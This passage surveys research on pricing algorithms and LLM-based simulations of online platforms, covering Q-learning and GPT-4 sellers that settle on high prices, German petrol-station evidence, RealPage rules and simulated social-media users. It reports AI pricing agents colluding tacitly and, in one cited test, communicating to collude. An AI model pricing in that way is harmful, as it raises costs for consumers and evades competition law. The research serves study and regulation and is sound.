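Software already sets many of the prices on online marketplaces, so economists can put the same kind of program into their simulations, whereas the Nasdaq modellers had to work out from trading records how human dealers behave. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that by 2015 more than a third of the sellers of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing. Much of this software follows the seller's instructions, such as "stay 10 cents below the cheapest rival, but never go under $12", but some of it learns by itself. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27% of the companies that sell repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning.

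Competition authorities worry that programs of the second kind could learn to keep prices high together without their owners ever agreeing to it. Economists call this tacit collusion.

### How Q-learning works

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, in which a program estimates by trial and error what each choice is worth. Suppose Ana and Ben sell the same phone case, which costs them $5. Every day, each seller sets a price of either $10 or $8. Twenty buyers a day choose the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

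| Daily profits | Ben charges $10 | Ben charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana charges $10 | $50 each | Ana $0, Ben $60 |
| Ana charges $8 | Ana $60, Ben $0 | $30 each |

If the two sellers competed only once, charging $8 would be a dominant strategy for both, and each would earn $30. But they compete every day, and each would earn $50 if both kept charging $10.

Ana's program doesn't know any of this. It keeps a table of estimates, one for each combination of yesterday's prices and the price it could charge today, which makes eight entries. An entry estimates the total profit that will follow, counting a dollar tomorrow as worth δ dollars today. After each day the program corrects the one entry it has just used:

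new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate for tomorrow's situation)

Here α is the learning rate, the weight the program gives to new experience. Let α be 0.1 and δ 0.9. Suppose both sellers charged $10 yesterday, and the table puts the value of charging $10 again at $400 and of cutting to $8 at $420. The program cuts, and earns $60. Ben's program has tended to answer cuts with $8, so the best estimate for tomorrow's situation is only $300, which is what earning $30 a day for ever is worth. The new estimate for cutting is

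0.9 × 420 + 0.1 × (60 + 0.9 × 300) = $411

After two more such cuts, the estimate is $396 and the program goes back to $10. If Ben's program had never reacted, the estimate would have climbed towards $600 and Ana's program would have kept undercutting.

The program also has to try prices that look bad, or it would miss any that had become good. It therefore picks prices at random, very often at first and then less and less.

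### High prices without an agreement

Calvano and colleagues let two such programs compete in a simulated market with slightly different products, so a price cut wins some but not all of the rival's customers. Each product costs 1 to supply, and the programs choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Each program's table has 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices it could charge after each of the 225 possible combinations of yesterday's prices. The competitive benchmark is 1.47, the equilibrium price for sellers who meet only once. One owner of both products would charge 1.92.

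The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session once neither program had changed its preferred choices for 100,000 rounds. They measured the share of the extra profit from monopoly pricing that the programs captured, where 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits.

| Setting | Share of the extra profit |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, main case | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
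| Four sellers | 56% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| A seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Programs that care little about the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

Short-sighted sellers have no reason to fear retaliation, so collusion should mostly disappear in the last row, and it does. Even competitive programs could score about 12%, because the 15 prices don't include the exact competitive price.

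Calvano and colleagues then tested whether the threat of retaliation kept prices high. Once a pair of programs had settled on their prices, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round. In a typical case, with both prices at 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round. Prices then climbed back over five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues considered this collusion in the economist's strict sense, meaning a reward for keeping prices high and a punishment for cutting them.

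### Objections to the experiment

The pricing programs learn very slowly. With mid-range settings, a session took 850,000 rounds, or about eight years if sellers changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before a session ends, and that companies could train their programs in a simulation before using them.

But training in advance only helps if what a program learns also works against a new rival. When the researchers paired programs from different sessions, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original time as the programs kept learning, but even 20,000 rounds at five minutes each would mean ten weeks of real losses. These tests paired only programs of the same type, and Calvano and colleagues list mixing different types as an open question.

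Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. Prices again settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, which in this market yields roughly 85% of the extra profit. The effect shrank with finer price steps. In this comparison, prices ended up 64% of the way with 15 possible prices, 33% with 50 and 23% with 200. This result is as much about training as about price steps, because a table for 200 prices has 8 million entries and the programs trained for only 2 million rounds. Whatever the cause, the 15-price result is a poor guide to the size of the effect, because real sellers can choose among thousands of prices.

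Their more serious objection concerns the punishment of price cuts. They confirmed that a forced price cut leads to a price war and then a recovery. But when they forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the other also responded with a low price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, as Epivent and Lambin had found earlier. In nine out of ten pairs, the two programs returned to the same prices from every possible starting point. A return to high prices after a cut is therefore not evidence that the programs have learned to punish cuts in particular.

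Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also computed the best possible reply to each program, with learning switched off. As Calvano and colleagues had found, a one-round price cut was rarely profitable, but a longer plan of well-chosen prices would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. The gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable. Calvano and colleagues had concluded that nobody could gain much by exploiting a trained program. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the earlier test missed the better plans because it covered only single price changes.

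In the phone-case example, suppose Ana's program has an estimate of $396 for cutting its price, from when Ben's program still reacted. If Ben's program has since stopped reacting, Ana's could earn far more by cutting, but it has stopped experimenting, so its estimate is never corrected. Prices stay high although nothing enforces them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) supports this possibility by proving that, under certain conditions, Q-learning sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without any punishment.

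A forecast depends on why prices are high. If the threat of retaliation holds them up, they should stay high when a seller tries to undercut. If they are high only because neither program tries other prices, a single seller who experiments, or a new entrant, could bring them down. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained programs with ones they had not trained against and turned off learning, prices dropped from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level.

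Results also depend on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted programs end up at competitive prices when they also work out what their other prices would have earned. An Amazon seller could buy a pricing program without knowing whether it learns this way.

### Steering shoppers towards cheaper sellers

A marketplace decides which products shoppers see, though it can't choose its sellers' pricing software. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) studied two display rules, first in theory and then with simulated Q-learning sellers.

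Under the simple rule, shoppers see only the few sellers with the lowest prices. If sellers compete, they cut prices down to cost to get on the page. Shoppers lose some variety, but in the model they still gain overall as long as the page shows more than about 37% of the products.

The rule can fail if sellers collude. Suppose five sellers offer the same lamp, which costs each of them $10. Ten shoppers a day would pay up to $20, and the marketplace displays only the cheapest seller, breaking ties at random. If all five charge $20, each earns $20 a day on average. A seller who charges $19.99 gets nearly $100 that day, but the others can respond by dropping to $10, after which nobody earns anything. With δ at 0.95, colluding is worth 20/0.05 = $400 and undercutting only about $100. Colluding sellers in the model do lower their prices a little, because with fewer of the cartel's products on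 display, a price cut on one takes fewer sales from the others. Shoppers are still worse off, because the lower price doesn't make up for the missing products.

The second rule also rewards past price cuts. A seller who cuts their price keeps the extra exposure on later days, as long as they don't raise the price again and no rival undercuts them by more than a set margin. If the margin is $3 and Ana cuts her price to $13, a rival would have to charge less than $10 to displace her and would lose money on every lamp. Ana can earn $30 a day for as long as she likes, compared with $20 in the cartel. Each seller therefore has a reason to undercut the cartel, however patient they are.

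The Q-learning sellers mostly behaved as the theory suggests. The simple rule lowered their prices, but not always by enough to make up for the lost variety, and it did worst when the sellers gave a lot of weight to future profits. Shoppers' gains from trade rose by more than 35% in the best cases under this rule, and sometimes by more than 75% under the second rule.

In the version published in *Econometrica*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) attribute the difference to turn-taking. Under the simple rule, sellers can share the market by taking turns being cheapest. Under the second rule, the displayed seller has no reason to give up its place. But this rule treats two sellers with the same price differently, and an honest newcomer may find it hard to get displayed.

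Marketplaces may also not want lower prices. Those that charge a fixed fee per sale earn more when lower prices increase sales, but those that take a percentage gain only if total revenue rises.

A platform could also let a program search for the rule. In *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022), the platform commits to a price ceiling that depends on the prices sellers post, and hides any seller whose price exceeds it. Two Q-learning sellers adapt to each candidate rule before the program scores it. Björkegren and colleagues took the same approach to credit scores, but measured responses in the field instead of simulating them.

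Sellers on many marketplaces also bid for advertising, and including ad bids in the model can reverse the forecast. In the simulations of *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), the programs choose both a price and an ad bid. When searching takes shoppers a lot of effort, the programs learn to bid less for ads. This lowers sellers' costs, and prices end up below the competitive level.

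### Sellers that use language models

Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, need no long training in a particular market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested them in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The LLM in these experiments represents a pricing tool that merchants can use, whereas in simulations of social media users it stands in for a person. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

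Two copies of GPT-4 set prices over 300 rounds. In every round, each model received the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written the round before. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention rivals' reactions or cooperation. The models could not communicate.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In the cautious version, they told the model not to take actions that "undermine profitability". In the other, they invited risky experiments and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the cautious one, and profits were close to the monopoly level. In the following table, the cost is again 1 and the last column is the profit measure from above.

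| Sellers | Average price | Share of the extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0% |
| GPT-4, undercutting mentioned | 1.69 | 55% |
| The same, also told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, cautious instructions | 1.79 | 43% |
| One owner of both products | 1.92 | 100% |

The third row is surprising given the theory. People and perfectly rational sellers collude less when they care less about the future, but telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits had almost no effect.

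Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in February 2026, two months after OpenAI released it. Its median result was a price of 1.72 and 60% of the extra profit. The average price was higher and the average profit lower, probably because prices went too high in a few runs. GPT-4 had come closer to monopoly profits with the same instructions, but the newer and far more capable GPT-5.2 still priced above the competitive level. In a 2025 follow-up, the group had found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

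To find out why, the researchers read the models' notes. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. They then rewound the simulation and replaced a model's notes with such a sentence. The model's next price was on average 0.04 higher than the original. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by the same amount. The notes therefore influence prices, but the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

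The evidence of punishment is also weak. With the cautious instructions, a 10-cent price cut by a rival was associated with an average cut of about 1 cent in the next round. With the other version of the instructions, the figure was only 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a scheme of rewards and punishments, but such a small average reaction would hardly deter a seller from trying a price cut.

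When a seller using the cautious instructions competed with one using the undercutting instructions, the undercutter earned more. Merchants who compare results might therefore rewrite their instructions, and prices would fall. The experiment leaves out this response because its instructions never change.

Other experiments give LLMs more ways to coordinate. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 study in which LLM-run companies chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the markets among themselves without exchanging messages. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 test by Andon Labs in which the models could communicate and did so to collude.

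### Evidence from real sellers

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing, such as how often it changed prices. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that affect profits, they used adoption by the brand's headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

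Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, they rose only if both had adopted a pricing algorithm. In the first working-paper version, from 2020, the estimated increase was 9% on average and 28% in two-station markets where both had adopted. Margins began to rise about a year after adoption.

Stations without competitors didn't gain, though they should have if the software were only predicting demand better. The pattern fits software that weakens competition, and the delay fits slow learning. But the researchers couldn't see the programs, so they can't tell whether the software learned to keep prices high or people adjusted its settings over time.

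On online marketplaces, people often write the pricing strategy themselves rather than leaving software to learn one. Leon Musolff's 2022 study of e-commerce found sellers whose software undercuts rivals step by step, then returns to a high price at set times to encourage them to raise their prices too. A simulation of self-learning programs would not forecast these increases, because the sellers design them.

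The simulations are most useful to forecasters for comparisons. They suggest that software raises prices more when rivals use it too, which the petrol station data confirm. They also suggest that a display rule that protects price cutters lowers prices more than one that looks only at today's price, but nobody has yet confirmed this with real sellers. Simulated price levels are much less reliable. In the Q-learning market, the margin over cost rises by about 64%, more than twice the increase in the German two-station markets. Simulated price levels also change with the price steps, the training time or a sentence in the instructions. For LLM sellers, the experiments so far show only that high prices can arise without anyone asking for them.

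### What the law covers

Regulators have acted mainly against software that competitors share. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose program recommends rents to landlords using data from competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar the program from using competitors' confidential data to set current rents, and would let it train on such data only if the data is at least a year old. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans pressuring others to adopt the prices it recommends.

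These measures target shared data, agreements and pressure. Two sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high share none of these, and antitrust law has traditionally required an agreement. Officials still expect companies to know what their software does. Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Merchants can't rely on a model's own assurances, such as GPT-4's answer that it would not help them collude.

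Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which they can't do with a human manager. The results on rematching show that authorities would need the rivals' programs as well, because a program that charges high prices against the competitor it learned with may look perfectly competitive against any other.

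## Social platforms: testing rules on software users

Facebook's engineers built WW, a simulation that runs artificial users on Facebook's real software, unlike the pricing simulations, which put realistic sellers into an invented market. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020) present WW in *WES* as an example of "web-enabled simulation", their term for testing a platform with artificial users on its own code.

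### Bots on the real software

The users in WW are bots, programs that operate test accounts. They skip the screens and buttons and call Facebook's back-end code directly. A friend request from one bot to another passes through the same code as a real one, in a system of several hundred million lines. Privacy settings and an extra layer of software keep the bots apart from real users, and Facebook separates their activity from its usage figures.

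A stand-alone model, like the one of Nasdaq, is a simplified version of the platform that contains only the features its programmers thought to include. Suppose a fault in Facebook let strangers see a private photo through a comment in a shared group. A stand-alone model would almost certainly lack that route, but a bot in WW could stumble on it. Ahlgren and colleagues suggest training bots to break one another's privacy to find such faults. The drawback is that WW can't run faster than Facebook's own software, and speeding up the bots can cause errors that would not occur at a normal pace.

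Running bots on a platform's real code doesn't make them behave like real users, though for some jobs that hardly matters. To find certain faults in Facebook's Messenger app, engineers only needed bots that regularly messaged one another, because a fault showed up as a drop in the number of messages. Forecasting the response to a new rule is harder, because the bots must respond to it roughly as people would.

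### Searching for rules that hinder scammers

The layer between the bots and the platform also lets engineers test rules without rewriting Facebook. They can limit what a bot does or hide some accounts from it. A program can then search many versions of a rule for the best one. Ahlgren and colleagues call this search automated mechanism design.

The scam simulation uses two kinds of bot. Scammer bots learn by trial and error, earning a reward for finding suitable targets. Target bots follow fixed rules that imitate likely victims. Each scammer bot faces its own version of the platform's rules, and the program scores each version by how much it hinders the scammer. A good version must also have little or no noticeable effect on normal users. This search may find rules that work even if Facebook can't tell who is a scammer, such as hiding likely victims from strangers.

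In an invented example, a scammer has time to message 100 strangers a day and earns 5 cents per message on average. An extra account costs 20 cents, and Facebook closes it after a day. The program searches for the best daily limit on messages to strangers.

| Limit per account | Scammer's messages from one account | Ordinary users who hit the limit | Scammer's profit from one extra account |
|---|---|---|---|
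| None | 100 | 0% | none needed |
| 20 | 20 | 0.5% | $0.80 |
| 10 | 10 | 2% | $0.30 |
| 3 | 3 | 15% | −$0.05 |

If the engineers will disturb at most 2% of ordinary users, and each scammer bot has only one account, the search picks a limit of 10 and forecasts that scam messages will fall by 90%. But a real scammer would open nine more accounts for $1.80 and send 100 messages as before. Only the limit of 3 makes extra accounts unprofitable, and it disturbs too many people. A better rule might apply that limit only to new accounts. The search can find this rule only if the bots can open accounts and the program can treat new accounts differently.

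### What Facebook has published

Ahlgren and colleagues withheld the details of how they impede scammers because the information is sensitive, and they gave no figures for how well the search worked. They reported that as many as a quarter of Facebook's most serious software faults arose from interactions between users, which ordinary single-user tests tend to miss.

*Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues, 2023) reports figures for a different use of WW, checking that Facebook's safety systems still work after code changes. In each test, one bot posts something, a second reports it, and a third plays the human reviewer. The program then checks that the platform responds as it did in a real case with the same features, for example by deleting the post.

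From 3 million records of real cases, the system produced 39 tests reliable enough for regular use, with an average pass rate of 99.84%. The larger pool of candidate tests raised coverage of the types of violation from 3.5% to 24.1% in one part of the safety system. These results, from the summer of 2022, show that WW can test whether a rule is still enforced, but they don't show whether scammers would respond to a new rule the way the bots do.

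### PolicySim: trained on real tweets

Bots like these can send messages, but they can't take offence at a post or write an angry reply, so some researchers use LLMs to simulate users. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated users on 924 real Twitter accounts. An LLM writes a profile of each person's likely identity, interests, posting style and habits, using the account's public details and up to 20 of its tweets.

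In each round, the LLM playing a user receives this profile, the latest news on a topic, a summary of the user's memories, a recommended post and a note on whether the user follows the post's author. It then chooses one or more actions: post, retweet, reply, like, dislike, follow, unfollow or do nothing. Following and unfollowing change which posts the user sees later.

Huang and colleagues trained the LLM on tweets from 2020, first to reproduce a given user's actions, then to prefer the user's real response to alternatives from the untrained model.

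The simulated platform has two kinds of rule. A recommendation program mixes posts from followed accounts, posts that match the user's interests, and headlines. An exposure rule sets the probability that a given user's posts reach others. A learning program adjusts these rules toward a goal the researchers choose. To encourage contact between people who disagree, for example, it receives a higher reward when author and reader hold opposite views, provided that the reader engages and the reaction isn't toxic. It usually shows the posts with the highest expected reward, but it also tries ones whose reward it may have underestimated.

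The next table shows how well the simulated users matched real ones.

| Test | Random baseline | Same LLM without the training | Trained LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same kind of action as the real user | 36% | 61% | 66% |
| Similarity of its posts to the user's own (out of 100) | 29 | 48 | 58 |
| Identified its own earlier posts | 21% | 40% | 56% |
| Realism, as judged by another LLM (out of 100) | 2 | 52 | 59 |

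The gain from training on the first test is five points, but scores on that test typically varied by 20 points or more around their average, so the gain could be due to chance. Llama 3, another LLM, scored 72 for realism without the training, which is higher than the trained model's score.

Huang and colleagues also simulated the reaction to the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. In the simulation, average support for anti-abortion laws fell quickly and then slowly recovered. They compared this with the path they had expected public opinion to take, and the match is weaker evidence than a match with polls would be. The LLM also dates from 2024, so its training text may have included reactions to the ruling.

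The learning program raised the share of interactions between people with opposing views from 4% to 56%, while toxicity fell. In a second test, a fifth of users began by posting a false claim, which reached 40% of users without the program and 24% with it. But the program was both trained and tested in the simulation, so it may have learned quirks of the LLM that real people don't share. A real user who suddenly saw mostly opposing views could also close the app, which the simulated users couldn't do.

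### A short-video platform run mostly by formulas

Calling an LLM for every decision is expensive, so *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses LLMs only for selected tasks in its simulation of apps like TikTok. This digital twin, a software copy of a real system, has four linked parts: users, videos, encounters between users and videos, and the platform.

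This simulation represents a video only as a list of features, such as its category, its hashtags and how strongly its opening seconds hook a viewer. Each simulated user has an attention span, a tendency to like or share, and a list of 50 numbers that represents their tastes.

1. If the opening is too weak for her, she swipes it away almost at once.
2. Otherwise, the program compares her 50 numbers with the video's. The closer the match, the longer she is likely to watch, with some random variation.
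3. Depending on how long she watched, she may like, share or comment on it.
4. If she liked it or watched more than 80% of it, her tastes shift towards cooking. If she skipped it within three seconds, they shift away.

LLMs can write user profiles and captions, plan what creators post and forecast which hashtags will become popular. When the budget runs low, the program uses stored answers or simple templates instead.

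The platform's rules are separate components, so researchers can replace one and leave everything else unchanged. Any difference in the results then comes from the rule or from chance. Under the promotion rule, for example, the platform shows a new video about 100 times, then about 500 more times if viewers respond well. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on trending hashtags and ran each setting with three different sets of random numbers.

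| | No intervention | Respond to current trends | Respond to trends forecast by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average watch time | 9.66 seconds | 9.67 seconds | 9.79 seconds |
| Inequality of views (0 = equal, 1 = one video gets all) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

In another experiment, GPT-4 planned three days of posts for some creators, while the others used a fixed template. Revenue from viewers' gifts was 3.6% higher with GPT-4, but revenue varied by more than that between runs.

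In the simulation, a few creators earned most of the money, as on real platforms, which Zhang and colleagues cite as evidence of realism. This is a weak test, because the program itself divides users into a few very active creators and a large majority who never post. In a more revealing check, GPT-4 wrote the user profiles instead of a template, and average watch time fell by 16%, about 12 times the effect of the best hashtag policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the simulation still needs adjusting and checking against a platform's own records. The simulated difference between two policies may be accurate even if the overall level is wrong, as with the students in the eBay experiment, but the researchers haven't tested this.

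### A simulated forum compared with a real one

Many earlier simulations with LLM users were run only once, and researchers judged by eye whether the results looked believable. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues ran a stricter test. They simulated the technology forum of Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit, 30 times for 30 days each and compared the results with 30 real periods of the same length.

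Standard LLMs tend to write too politely for a forum like this, so the researchers used one without the usual safety training. They calibrated population growth and posting rates on ten samples of real Voat data and used a separate set of 30 periods for the comparison.

| Per 30 days | Simulated forum | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| New threads | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
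| Share of new threads started by the most active 1% | 5% | 30% |
| Average toxicity of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.116 | 0.031 |

The first two rows match well, but the researchers had set the parameters that largely determine them. The simulation did worse on patterns that depended more on the agents' own behaviour. It lacked Voat's few extremely active users, and repeated exchanges between the same two users were less common. Its opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as Voat's, while its comments were about 15% less toxic. A platform that used this simulation to test a rule against abuse would therefore overestimate abuse in opening posts and underestimate it in comments.

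The agents had no memory of their own, which may explain why so few of them formed lasting exchanges. Their personalities also strongly affected the results. In a smaller test, giving the agents neutral descriptions cut average toxicity by 47%.

### Comparing simulated and real experiments

A simulation can get a forum's everyday activity wrong and still correctly predict the effect of a rule change. Comparing how the same change affects simulated and real people is therefore a more useful test than comparing their everyday activity.

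In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate 13,835 users of X. In each of 20 rounds, every simulated user received 40 real tweets and could like, comment, repost or follow. The researchers compared four ways of drawing attention to reliable news.

| Feed | Actions on news per user per round | News as a share of all actions |
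|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two news posts, shown as if from celebrities | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Two news posts, moved to the top | 1.62 | 40.8% |

We can compare the simulation's results for added posts with a real experiment. Xudong Yu and co-authors reported in 2024 that steering YouTube's recommendations towards news raised the share of news on offer by 12.0 percentage points and the share of news that people watched by 16.3 points, or 1.36 points of attention for each extra point of news offered. The simulation gave 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

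The numbers are close, but one experiment counted videos watched on YouTube and the other counted likes and similar actions on a copy of X. The YouTube result was also already known. Li and colleagues say a stronger test would be to publish the simulation's forecast before running the experiment on people.

No comparable experiment exists for the other two changes, and the largest effect in the table is also the most doubtful. In the unchanged feed, 70% of the simulated actions went to the first three posts. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, while the LLM receives all 40 posts at once as a single text. LLMs are known to treat different parts of a long text unequally, so the simulation can't separate the effect of a post's place in the feed from the effect of its place in the prompt.

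Results elsewhere are mixed. Li and colleagues cite a study in which LLM agents reproduced 76% of the findings of marketing experiments, and another in which LLMs' answers varied less than people's.

### When LLMs are more honest than people

Whether people game a rule often depends on whether they notice that honesty is their best strategy. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested this with rules that assign people to schools, jobs or nurseries. Under deferred acceptance, each applicant submits a ranked list and applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps its best applicant and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until nobody is rejected. Submitting their true ranking is a dominant strategy for applicants. A modified version gives applicants better results overall but sometimes rewards a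 false ranking.

| Share who submitted their true ranking | LLMs | People in a comparable experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
| Modified version | 87% | about 70% |

People were more honest under the modified version, even though lying can help them there. The LLMs, versions of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the theory more closely than people did. A school authority that tested both rules on LLMs would have expected almost everyone to be honest and ranked the two rules in the wrong order. LLMs may follow the theory closely partly because their training text contains many explanations of deferred acceptance.

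The LLMs were about four percentage points less likely to submit their true ranking when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools, although the rules were the same. Hoshino and colleagues were interested in LLMs that act on people's behalf. If the applicants on a real platform were LLMs, the left-hand column would be the relevant forecast.

### The simulation has rules of its own

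The designer of a simulation must decide who meets whom, who acts first and what everyone can see. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows that these seemingly technical choices can change the result. Four LLM buyers, who valued an item at $100, $90, $70 and $50, traded with four LLM sellers, whose costs were $30, $45, $65 and $85. (The experiment used plain numbers, shown here as dollars.) In the best possible outcome, the first three buyer-seller pairs trade and gain $70, $45 and $5, for a total of $120. Chupilkin kept the LLMs, values and instructions the same and changed only the way the LLMs traded.

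| Trading rule | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the best offers | 88.6% |
| Traders arrive one at a time in random order and accept or post offers | 71.5% |
| Sellers post prices, and buyers choose | 66.5% |
| Buyers post prices, and sellers choose | 66.2% |
| Random pairs each make one offer | 56.4% |

Results also depended on the combination of rule and LLM. Gemini achieved 100% with sealed prices but only 35% when traders arrived one at a time. Claude Sonnet achieved 81% when traders arrived one at a time and 33% in random pairs.

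LLMs at least respond to rules, which is necessary for testing rules in a simulation. But a platform forecasting the effect of a new fee has to choose the order in which its simulated sellers move, and that choice could affect the forecast more than the fee does. Chupilkin recommends routinely varying such details and reporting the results. His experiment has no human comparison group, so it can't show which of the five results is closest to what people would do.

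### Tactics nobody has tried yet

Lucas's objection applies to LLM users too, since a good match with behaviour under the old rule doesn't show how people will game the new one. Suppose that in December 2017, a month before Facebook began to reward posts that started conversations, someone had trained an LLM simulation of the platform on that year's posts and shown that its users wrote and commented like real ones. The training posts would have come from people who had less reason to provoke anger. After the change, the simulated users might well have gone on posting as before, while the Polish party's real social media team moved to mostly negative posts.

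Several features of these simulations make new tactics unlikely. The agents in Tomašević and colleagues' simulation do what seems appropriate for their role, and by design they don't seek attention or any other reward. PolicySim's training favours what a user did in 2020 over other possible responses, so a closer fit to past behaviour may make a new tactic less likely. The agents also choose from short lists of actions. In Li and colleagues' simulation they can only like, comment, repost or follow, so they can't open 10,000 accounts or bet on the result.

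An LLM might still suggest a trick it has read about, such as asking followers to comment. That would help with familiar tricks but wouldn't show it can find new ones. Researchers could test this by taking an LLM whose training text ends before a real rule change, giving it the new rule and something to gain, and seeing whether it comes up with the tactics people later used. None of the studies described here did this.

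Ahlgren and colleagues have the strongest reply. Their bots don't need to resemble typical users, because the engineers can reward them for breaking the rules. Such a bot may find tricks no user has tried yet. A trick it finds in the code would probably work on the real platform too, so Facebook could fix the flaw before anyone exploited it. The researchers also propose training the bots and the rules against each other. In the scam example, bots that can open accounts would respond to the limit of 10 by opening ten accounts, and the program would then look for a better rule. This kind of learning can produce behaviour nobody wrote into the software, as when the pricing programs in the previous section arrived at high prices by themselves.

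Using bots to find tricks works best when the tricks involve only the platform's software. A bot can't phone a buyer, as eBay sellers did, or pay real people to play a song, unless a programmer has thought to add that action. Finding a trick also doesn't show how many people would use it, which depends on costs like those that Björkegren and colleagues measured in Kenya. If the bots find nothing, they may have had too little time or too few options. In 2020 Ahlgren and colleagues listed learning on both sides as an open research problem.

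The builders of LLM simulations generally claim less. Li and colleagues see theirs as a way to choose which ideas to test on people. *Y Social* (2024), which describes the software behind the Voat study, argues that researchers can test "what-if scenarios" more cheaply and ethically on simulated users. Huang and colleagues add that a trial on a live platform reveals harm only after real users have suffered it. A simulation could therefore be worth running first even if it misses most new tactics, as long as nobody treats a result that shows no problems as proof that the rule is safe.

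The LLMs in these studies were also far from the best available in late 2026. PolicySim's model has only 3 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024. A stronger model given a profit goal and a wide choice of actions might find tricks that these models missed. Platforms could check this on their own past rule changes, since they know which tactics people used afterwards.
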